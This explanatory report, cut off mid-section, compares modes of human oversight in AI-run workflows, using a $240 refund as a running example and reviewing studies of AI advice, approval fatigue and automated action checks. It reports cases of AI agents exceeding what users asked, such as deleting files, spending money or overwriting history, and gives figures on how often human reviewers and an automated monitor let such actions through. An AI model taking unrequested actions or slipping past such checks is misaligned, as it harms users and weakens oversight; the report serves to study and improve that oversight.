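# Human oversight in AI-run workflows: advice, approval, fixed human steps and escalation

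## The roles people can have in an AI-run workflow

An AI-run workflow is a process, such as handling a refund or a fault report, in which an AI system carries out most of the steps from receiving a request to closing the case. Organisations usually keep people in these workflows to catch errors, do what the software cannot or may not do, or take responsibility for the result. This is called human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS adds that simply putting a person into the process is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. Much depends on which steps the person does, what prompts their involvement, and what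 the software does in the meantime.

### One refund, six arrangements

When a customer asks an online shop for a refund on a $240 order, people or software have to receive and understand the request, gather data (the order, the delivery record and the returns policy), formulate a solution, approve it, communicate it to the customer and close the case. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) uses this sequence of steps to sort the ways people and AI systems share service work into six modes.

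In the human-augmented mode, an employee does every step. The AI system summarises the chat, looks up the returns policy and suggests questions, but the employee can ignore all of it. In the human-in-command mode, the AI system does the early steps and produces a complete proposal to refund $240 to the original card, along with a drafted message to the customer. Nothing happens until the proposal is approved by an employee, who then sends the message and closes the case.

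The human-augmented and human-in-command modes differ less than they appear to. Wulf and colleagues illustrate the human-augmented mode with the Copilot assistant in Microsoft Dynamics 365 Customer Service, which can draft a chat reply for the employee to review, edit and send. Their human-in-command example is Salesforce's Service Replies, where the employee sends an AI-written reply with one click or edits it first. The two features are nearly the same, although Wulf and colleagues write that the AI in the Microsoft case "does not draft full responses", shortly after describing its drafting button. A workable way to distinguish the modes is by whether the employee had already worked through the case when the draft appeared.

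In the human-in-the-process mode, the AI system runs the whole refund except for a step that the designers reserved for a person, such as inspecting the returned item in the warehouse. The workflow pauses for that step and then continues by itself. In the study's example, ServiceNow's workflow software opens an incident for a machine fault, waits for a service manager to approve sending a technician, and then schedules the visit. The human step can therefore be an approval, as in human-in-command, but in this mode the process map contains one set task for the person, and the AI system takes the case back once the task is done.

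Under human-in-the-loop, the AI system completes the refund alone unless its confidence is low, and otherwise passes the case to an employee. ServiceNow's Virtual Agent hands over the case, with the full transcript, when its confidence score falls below a threshold, typically around 60%. Wulf and colleagues' diagram places the confidence check after the AI has formulated a solution, but ServiceNow's score measures only how likely it is that the software has correctly recognised what the customer wants. A refund request can therefore score 99% even when the shop doesn't owe a refund.

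The remaining two modes have no planned human step. In the human-on-the-loop mode, a supervisor watches live conversations on a dashboard and can move any of them to an employee. In the human-out-of-the-loop mode, nobody watches. For example, in Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Field Service, sensors detect unusual vibration and the software creates a work order, books a technician and orders parts. This is nearly the same job as the ServiceNow machine fault, but without the manager's approval, so the mode was somebody's choice and did not follow from the nature of the task.

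Wulf and colleagues derived the six modes by asking two questions about each activity. The first is whether the person, the AI system, or both are responsible for it. The second is whether the person gets involved because the workflow has a set step for them, because an uncertain AI system escalates to them, or because they decide to step in as a supervisor.

A third question is what happens if the person does nothing, perhaps because they are at lunch or their queue is full. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) human factors design standard, in *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), lists ten levels of automation. Two neighbouring levels are a system that acts once the user approves and a system that gives the user a limited time to veto before it acts. The two might look almost identical on a refund clerk's screen. But if the clerk is away, the customer waits for a $240 refund under the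 approval design, while the shop pays it after 30 minutes under the veto design.

| Mode | Who handles the refund | What brings a person in | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-augmented | Employee does every step; AI supplies information and suggestions | The case belongs to the person from the start | The case stands still |
| Human-in-command | AI receives, gathers and formulates; employee approves, communicates and closes | Every proposal | No refund and no message |
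| Human-in-the-process | AI does everything except a reserved step, such as inspecting the item | The workflow reaches that step | The workflow stays paused |
| Human-in-the-loop | AI does every step unless it escalates | A rule or low confidence | Escalated cases wait; all others go through |
| Human-on-the-loop | AI does every step while a supervisor watches | The supervisor's own judgment | The refund goes through |
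| Human-out-of-the-loop | AI does every step | Nothing | The refund goes through |

The last column is an inference from the definitions of the modes, and real products can differ. For instance, ServiceNow transfers the customer to a live employee only if one is available. The designers still have to decide what the customer sees when no one is, such as overnight.

The study's taxonomy is useful mainly as a vocabulary, because the evidence behind it is thin. Wulf and colleagues collected their material in April and May 2025 from public sources: product pages, technical documentation, promotional videos, white papers and corporate blogs. These sources show what vendors offer, but little about how employees use the products after a company buys them. The study lists three platforms as cases, but its analysis and conclusion refer to four. The human-in-the-process case is a composite that illustrates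 the "potential" of such platforms. Wulf and colleagues did not measure error rates, handling times or satisfaction under any mode, and they call for research that does. They also advise on which mode suits which task and risk, and recommend better than 95% accuracy before people leave the process altogether, but no measurement in the study supports that number.

### The same names with other meanings

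Other people already use this vocabulary differently. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which name three forms of oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Pratesi and Siebert reproduce the definitions in *Human Agency and Oversight*. "In the loop" means a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the expert group thought in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". "On the loop" means people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it while it runs. "In command" means people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it, or not to use it at all.

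Under the expert group's definition, a person in the loop can step into every decision, while under Wulf and colleagues' definition that person never sees most of them. The meanings of "in command" differ even more. The European term describes the managers who decide whether the shop uses AI for refunds, whereas the six-mode study uses it for the clerk with the approval button.

The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), shows that the European usage is still current but has shifted a little. Its example of a human in the loop is an employee who validates and signs a decision on a social benefit that an AI system has drafted. The employee has to act every time, whereas the expert group asked for a capability to intervene. Wulf and colleagues call this required sign-off human-in-command, while datos.gob.es uses "in command" only for governance.

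A rule can fail when its writer and its reader define a term differently. Suppose a finance director writes, "Refunds above $200 require a human in the loop," and means, as the Spanish portal does, that an employee approves each one. A developer who learned the terms from the six-mode study builds a check that sends a refund to an employee only if the software's confidence is below 80%. The software rates its solution to a $240 request 93% likely to be right and pays the refund without any employee seeing the case. The director and the developer both think they followed the rule, and the logs record a confidence check that worked as designed.

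The terms can also be misread in the other direction. Suppose an operations team writes "human in command for all refunds" and means that a person must approve each proposal. A compliance officer following the European guidelines then drafts a policy under which management authorises the use of AI for refunds and reviews it every quarter, so the $240 again goes out unapproved. Or an engineer might read the expert group's statement that a human in the loop is often neither possible nor desirable and think it is about escalation. The engineer then does something the group never advised and removes the only route by which a doubtful case could reach an employee. Such misunderstandings matter more where the law requires human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

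The safest way to write a rule is to leave out the labels and answer the three questions directly: "An employee must approve any refund above $200 before it is paid. If no one responds, the refund stays unpaid."

Newer scales for AI agents (AI systems that plan and act over many steps) also define the same roles differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent contacts the "approver" only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval for a consequential action, so most refunds would never reach this person. That is closer to human-in-the-loop than to human-in-command. Two later works restate the scale but describe this level differently. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the approver steps in when the agent meets a blocker it cannot resolve, and in *TrustX Agent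 Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), when specified risk scenarios need approval. The "consultant" is the user in the 2025 scale, but in an older scale by Morris and colleagues, also covered in *Defining AI Agents*, it is the AI, which helps only when a person calls on it.

From here on, this report uses the terms as the table defines them. Human-in-the-loop means that the AI works alone until a rule or low confidence requires it to hand the case, or one decision in it, to a person. This handover is called an escalation, and the event or condition that starts it is called the trigger. Human-in-command means that a person must approve each complete proposal. The label "policy sense" marks any use of the European meaning.

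### Where the terms came from

Some of the confusion over "human in the loop" is as old as the phrase. For *Human Where?* (2022), Anderson and Fort searched the Internet Archive and Google Scholar for early uses. The first clear printed use they found is in a 1958 report of the US Naval Research Laboratory, though they suspect that engineers were saying it in the 1940s. The setting was missile fire control, and the loop was a control loop, in which a system measures its error, corrects it and measures again. The human operator who tracked the target was an awkward link in that loop. Birmingham and Taylor, who studied such systems in 1954, observed that people adapt to make up for a bad design. This helps the designer, but it makes any fixed mathematical description of the operator inaccurate. They wanted the person's task to be, where practicable, "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier".

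The human in the loop was at first a component, which engineers would simplify and, where they could, replace. In 1963 Joseph Shea, manager of the Apollo programme, listed "man out of the loop" among several catchphrases in use and suggested that the issue often came down to semantics. "On the loop" appears in 2000 in work on touch-feedback devices, and by 2011 it described people monitoring the planning of drone missions. In machine learning, "human in the loop" came to mean people training an algorithm, and *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) still reports that as a frequent meaning. Human Rights Watch, writing about autonomous weapons in 2012, considered a person in the loop if the weapon needed a human to start its action and on the loop if a human could abort it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people on the loop as supervisors who intervene only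 when necessary, which could easily be confused with escalation. Anderson and Fort list at least ten meanings of "human in the loop" alone.

For "in command" they point to the 2019 guidelines, with a footnote about unpublished online uses from 2017. The policy sense was already in use that year. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body, adopted an opinion on AI on 31 May 2017, almost two years before the guidelines. In the press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (EESC, 2017), rapporteur Catelijne Muller called for a human-in-command approach and said that people should control "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives".

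Anderson and Fort mainly object that the terms mix two opposite views of people, as components to remove and as overseers to rely on. For ethical purposes, they would drop the terms and instead rate how far people take part in building a technology. That rating is of limited help in designing a refund desk, but the distinction between components and overseers is useful there. An employee who inspects returned shoes is a component of the workflow, and one who approves 400 refunds a day may well work as a component too, despite having the title of overseer. Anderson and Fort are also sceptical of "in command" as a safeguard, because shutting off an AI system that is deep inside a production line would not solve most of the problems that come up.

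A separate tradition classifies automation by level instead of by the human's place in a loop. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces graduated levels of automation to their ten-level scale, and follows the idea through the levels of driving automation to the agent scales of the 2020s. Levels are good at showing small differences, such as approval versus veto, but less good at describing a whole workflow, because different steps can be at different levels. In a single refund, for example, fetching the order may be fully automatic while inspecting the item is fully manual.

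### Who is really deciding

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) argues that many systems labelled "human-in-the-loop" are actually AI-in-the-loop, meaning that a person controls the process and the AI supports that person. In its example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury, and the software points out the diabetes and suggests reconsidering. The physician may reply that acute pain matters more in this case, or may change the prescription. A video recommender, by contrast, takes corrections from people but selects the videos itself. The physician's process would exist without the AI, and by that test a human-augmented refund desk is also AI-in-the-loop, because the employees would still issue refunds without the software, though presumably more slowly.

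What to measure depends on whether the system or a person makes the decision. Accuracy is a fair first measure for a system that decides by itself. When a person decides, Natarajan and colleagues want to know whether the person and the system together get better results, so they consider it essential to test what each component contributes. They also point out that one kind of system can contain the other. For example, checking whether a return arrived within the 30-day window is a well-defined job for software, even when an employee decides the case.

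The idea behind "AI-in-the-loop" is older than the term, and *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* calls it "algorithm-in-the-loop" decision-making. The term is also ambiguous. Wulf and colleagues cite work by Jakubik and colleagues that uses "AI-in-the-loop" for artificial experts that learn from human reviewers and take over repetitive reviews from them, which is close to the opposite meaning.

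Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, apply the distinction to AI agents and expect authority to shift from people to agents over time. Early systems assist a person who makes the decisions. As agents become able to act, people step in only when there is risk, uncertainty or ambiguity, or when a policy requires it. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated human approval of similar actions may show which decisions a company can safely automate.

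A long run of approvals may also reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The FAA distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. An employee who approves the $240 refund although the order history shows that the shop paid it last week commits an error of commission, accepting the output despite available evidence against it. A supervisor who misses a string of duplicate refunds because the dashboard raised no flag commits an error of omission. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI-suggested ratings. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were also affected.

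The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) doubts that a process is always human-run just because a person makes the final decision. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. Where people rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is deciding automatically and to arrange oversight accordingly. If a clerk approves a hundred proposals in a row, the AI system may be very good or the clerk may not be paying attention. To find out which, someone has to look at cases where the proposal was wrong.

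Human-in-the-loop designs have a different weak point because they rely on the AI system to pick out the cases that need a person. The system therefore needs to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Of the refunds it rates 80% sure, for example, 80% should be right. A calibrated system can still be inaccurate, and its scores can be useless for choosing which cases to escalate, as when it rates every case at 50% and is right half the time. The system also needs a mechanism for handing cases over to a person. The EDPS warns that without one, a system may detect high uncertainty and carry on anyway.

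Suppose the shop does build one, and the AI system must escalate any refund decision whose estimated probability of being right is below 80%, the uncertainty threshold. If the system estimates exactly 80% for each of a thousand refunds, all of them go through. If its estimates are well calibrated, about 200 of those refunds are wrong, as the shop knew when it chose the threshold. If the system is overconfident and only 60% are right, 400 wrong refunds go out without an employee seeing them.

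## AI advice, and AI proposals that need human approval

In the human-augmented and human-in-command modes, an employee handles or approves every refund, so a wrong answer from the AI system costs the shop money only if an employee accepts it. Researchers have found that how often people accept wrong answers varies a great deal with how the work is set up.

### How the two arrangements work

Under the human-augmented mode, the $240 refund starts with an employee reading the customer's chat. The software shows a summary of the conversation beside the chat. In the Microsoft product that Wulf and colleagues describe, the employee can also type a question into a separate tab, such as whether the returns policy covers opened boxes. The software answers from the company's knowledge base and from outside websites that the company trusts. It also suggests next steps, such as asking the customer when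 the parcel arrived. The employee may ask, or may skip the question because the delivery record already gives the date. If the software breaks down, the refund takes longer, but the employee can still finish it.

Under human-in-command, the employee opens a case that already contains a proposed refund and a drafted message, and must send, edit or reject them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes different ways that existing agent software handles this review step. LangChain, a toolkit for building AI agents, lets the reviewer change the details of an action before approving it, which on a refund desk might mean lowering $240 to $190. The coding agent Devin lets the reviewer attach comments to a plan. Designers also have to decide where a rejected proposal goes, because someone still has to answer the customer.

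Malmqvist and Barber (2026), in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, describe a strict version of human-in-command for British planning offices, which must publish planning applications but hide the personal information in them. The software lists each name, address or signature it finds, and removes an item only after an officer confirms it. In a controlled trial before live use, reviewers accepted 92% of the suggestions, and the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35. But an approval step doesn't automatically cover what the AI system fails to propose. The software found only 92% of the signatures in the test documents, and an officer who checks only its list can't catch the rest.

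Advice can easily turn into approval when the software drafts replies, as the Microsoft and Salesforce products do. An employee who presses the drafting button before working out the refund can end up approving the software's proposal instead of using it as advice, and the software may log the same click either way.

### What advice does for support staff

The best-known evidence on AI advice comes from a chat assistant that ran on GPT-3, a language model several generations behind today's. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support staff, most of them in the Philippines, at a company that sells business software. The company introduced the assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the staff saw its output, and they could ignore or edit it.

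Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, an increase of 0.30 from a base of 1.97. Their chats were 3.7 minutes shorter than the usual 43, and they handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which is hard to distinguish statistically from no change, and customer satisfaction stayed about the same.

The gains varied widely around the average. Less skilled and less experienced staff resolved 30% more issues per hour, and people with two months in the job and the assistant did as well as colleagues with more than six months and no assistant. The most skilled staff gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. This makes sense given that the developers gave extra weight to top performers' chats when they trained the assistant. New staff were in effect learning the experts' habits, but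 the assistant suggested little that the experts didn't already do.

Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so this was not a randomised trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each person's results before and after they got the assistant, and with those of colleagues who did not have it yet. When the software went down, staff who had used it still worked faster than they had before its introduction, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. This is encouraging for a human-augmented desk, which depends on employees who can handle a case without help.

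*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week randomised experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in January and February 2024. It covered 5,940 support staff with less than a year in the job, who handled chats about refunds, returns, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees. Of these, 2,895 got an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

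Access to the assistant cut the time to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, and raised customer ratings by 0.042 on a five-point scale. These effects are small partly because staff used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the suggestions made diagnosis 27.6% faster, shortened chats by 4.1% and raised ratings by 0.184 points. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days stayed at about 38%, so by this measure staff did not solve more problems.

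Among the top fifth of staff, judged by their earlier ratings, the assistant lowered ratings and led more customers to contact support again. Alibaba's staff handle several chats at once, and when the top performers used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted a routine that had worked well. Both field studies found some loss of quality among the best people, which a manager who looks only at the team's average would miss.

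Staff at Alibaba could send the AI's draft with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it. They sent drafts unchanged about three times as often as they edited them, and unedited sending rose over the four weeks while editing stayed level. Nearly 18% of the staff never used the tool, and 6% used it in every chat. Although all of them were officially receiving advice, in practice some were writing their own replies and others were approving the AI's. The unedited messages may well have been fine, but click counts don't show whether anyone had read them carefully.

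### When adding a person makes the result worse

Both field studies compared staff who had AI with staff who did not. Neither included chats that the AI handled alone, so the studies can't show whether involving an employee made the results better or worse.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They express each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

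The effect of combining people with AI depended most on which was better at the task alone. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding a person lowered performance (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the collection tested different tasks using the same screen and an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

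Some arithmetic shows how this affects an approval step. Let *a* be the share of AI proposals that are right, *d* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer puts right, and *f* the share of right proposals that the reviewer spoils. After the review, the share of right results is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

so review helps only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*. Suppose the shop's AI system gets 95% of refunds right. Of 1,000 proposals, 50 are wrong. A clerk who corrects 20 of those but wrongly changes 3% of the 950 good ones, which is 28 or 29 refunds, leaves the shop with more wrong refunds than it started with. At 95% accuracy, *d* has to be more than 19 times *f*. At 70% accuracy, 2.4 times is enough. This counts every error as equal, which they aren't. A clerk who lowers the overall accuracy may still be worth having if the 20 corrected refunds were for $2,000 each.

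Results in the 2024 analysis also depended on the type of task. Combinations showed a performance loss on decisions between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and an apparent gain on creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), although the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A refund involves both types of task, because someone has to decide whether to pay and then explain the decision to an angry customer, which is closer to creation. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is roughly what happens at an approval step. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

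Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so their results may not hold for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. It is worse than the 2024 figure, but the margins of error overlap, so there is no good evidence of a decline.

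Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks. Explanations had shown no effect in 2024 but were now associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as leads for further experiments, since the studies that divided the work may also differ in other ways. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, two largely separate collections of experiments both indicate that when an AI system is better than a person at making a decision, having the person review the whole decision makes it worse on average.

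Companies may have reasons to keep the approval step other than catching errors. A customer may want someone to complain to, or the law may require a person to approve the proposal. But a company that keeps the step to catch errors should find out how many its reviewers catch.

### What reviewers let through

The largest datasets on approval come from coding agents because they ask for approval so often. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, long asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a piece of work.

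The 97% could mean that nearly all the commands were harmless. To test reviewers on a command known to be dangerous, Anthropic hired a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the prompt did no damage.

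Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 planted dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This pattern is usually called approval fatigue, where people see so many requests that they stop reading them. However, each tester met only one planted command, so the drop compares different people rather than the same people as they tire.

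The test conditions differed from those at a refund desk. The testers were working in a test environment, on code that was not theirs, and had little to lose. The prompts interrupted their real task, and approving was the quickest way back to it. A refund clerk's main job may be reviewing, and the clerk knows the returns policy and may be held responsible for a bad payment, all of which should help in catching errors. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a wrong refund usually looks like any other refund. The test gives strong evidence that frequent approval prompts are a poor safeguard on their own, but it doesn't give a detection rate that a shop could use for planning.

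People also avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving AI agents and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had contained too little information. For example, a short command can look like a routine installation but run whatever code a script contains. A company that requires a clerk to approve every refund therefore can't assume that the clerk reviews each one.

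Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that reviewers did much better in a setting closer to ordinary office work. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated day in which an AI agent took 18 actions, such as spending money, sending messages and deleting files. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of those seven, compared with 86% of the planted commands in Anthropic's test. Their prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused.

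The test closest to service work comes from medicine, where doctors increasingly answer patients' online messages from AI drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts. The researchers deliberately included four with serious errors. One misspelt the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

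At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The sample is small, the patients were fictitious, and the figures do not show how many mistakes the doctors would have made writing from scratch. But the doctors were experts reviewing complete messages in their own field, with no other task to get back to, so they lacked the coding testers' excuses.

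*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live hospital pilots made little use of AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a rural US health system and concluded that errors in the drafts can take up doctors' time. The frequent editing is somewhat reassuring, but the drafts tended to be longer than doctors' own replies, and a doctor can shorten a draft without noticing that its advice is wrong.

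Human review can work well. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinicians' speech into medical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise that something is missing. Two of the four errors planted in the doctors' simulation were omissions, in which the draft failed to mention an emergency.

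Reviewers seem to do better when errors are common. The coding testers met one bad command in a session, and most of them missed it. The doctors had four bad drafts in 18, and Yan's participants had seven bad actions in 18 and did best. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure of the cause, but the researchers who ran the doctors' simulation also suggest that vigilance may have dropped because most of the drafts were fine. If they are right, improving the AI system makes human approval less effective. If the shop raises its AI's accuracy from 80% to 98%, it will have far fewer wrong refunds, but its clerks will probably catch a smaller share of them.

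### Ways to make approval work better

Fewer approval prompts do not guarantee better review, though asking less often is the simplest response to approval fatigue. Yan also tested a design in which people set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: allow, ask or never. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but these participants let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Setting the rules also took time, and the total time spent was not reliably lower.

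Another option is to bundle related actions into one decision. A refund proposal already does this, since the clerk approves the payment and the message together, not each database query along the way. A shop could go further and show 20 similar refunds on one screen. This reduces the number of clicks, but the clerk may not read 20 lines any more carefully than 20 screens, and could overlook one bad refund among 19 good ones.

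The 39% rejection rate makes approval of whole plans look promising, but users may reject a plan because it contains a mistake, because they have changed their mind or because they want a different approach. Anthropic did not plant faulty plans to measure how many people would catch. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plans more directly, with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. An AI agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how far people could intervene at each stage. People repaired faulty plans and fixed errors during execution. But plausible plans led them to trust wrong results, taking part was mentally tiring, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. In terms of the formula above, plan review raised both *d* and *f*.

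Designers can also change what the reviewer sees. A clerk can easily click through a prompt that reads "Approve case 88120?" A more specific prompt would give the clerk a reason to stop: "Pay $240 to the customer's card. The shop already refunded this order last Tuesday. You cannot reverse this payment." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

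Showing a reviewer one action at a time can hide a pattern. Three $80 refunds to the same customer may each fall within the rules but together cover the price of an order the customer kept. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links each request to the effects of earlier actions. It compares this screen with three others, one of which lists the same facts in chronological order. That comparison is useful because it isolates the effect of how the facts are arranged. With only 20 volunteers per screen, though, the study could easily miss a modest difference.

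A company could use planted test cases to measure how well its own reviewers catch errors. The shop could add one wrong proposal to every 200 real ones, block the resulting payment and record whether the clerk approves it. A clerk who handles 400 proposals a day would see two planted ones a day, or 50 in five weeks. If the clerk catches 30 of the 50, the detection rate is 60%, give or take about 14 points. The coding study and the doctors' simulation both used planted errors to measure people's performance, but neither tested whether regular planted errors keep reviewers alert. That seems plausible, at least if staff hear about the ones they miss. The planted errors have to resemble real mistakes, or staff will learn to spot the planted ones.

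The design with the most test data is a second automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's version. Read-only actions and edits inside the user's project skip the check. A fast filter gives a yes or no on everything else and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding. The check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't persuade it to approve. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job, and after repeated blocks a person takes over.

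The second stage reduces the number of harmless actions that are blocked, but it lets more unwanted ones through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not mean that the user wants to overwrite its history.

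In the tester study, the automated check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), and people stopped six that it had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), and the other 110 would have got past both. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

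Data from real use also favour the automated check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

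Automated review did less well in Yan's independent experiment, where about 46% of the unrequested actions went ahead, slightly more than when people approved each action. This is possibly because a reviewer can often recognise a dangerous command from the command itself, while an unwanted purchase is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it. Refund errors can be of either type. An automated check can catch every duplicate payment by comparing payments with the order history. It is harder to judge whether a scratched table deserves a partial refund, and a second model may well make the same mistake as the first.

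Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Some of its keenest customers set a different limit, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses the automated check for all coding but personally reads every code review that Claude writes for colleagues before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has set the check not to approve emails or chat messages to other people, which make up most of the work on a refund desk.

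## Human steps fixed in advance, and the tasks people keep

The Garner Health manager who stops the automated check from approving emails reserves that action for people and leaves the rest to software. In the human-in-the-process mode, designers make this kind of choice for a whole workflow. They decide before any case arrives which step a person will carry out, and the AI system does the other steps.

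### How a workflow pauses and resumes

In the ServiceNow machine-fault example, the workflow stops until a service manager decides whether to send a technician. Wulf and colleagues reserve this step for a person because it requires judgment about business impact, cost and the use of staff.

To build this, designers need a process map, which lists the steps and the routes between them. When a case reaches the human step, the software saves what it has found, what it has done and where it should resume. The manager might not answer until the next morning, long after the AI system's session has ended, so a chat history is a poor place to keep this information. Oracle A-Team, a group of engineers at the software company Oracle, recommends storing important identifiers and decisions as structured data. Its sample handover note includes the problem (a supplier's name matched two records), the current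 status (the software has not created an order), the decision needed (which of the two suppliers to use) and the step at which the workflow should resume.

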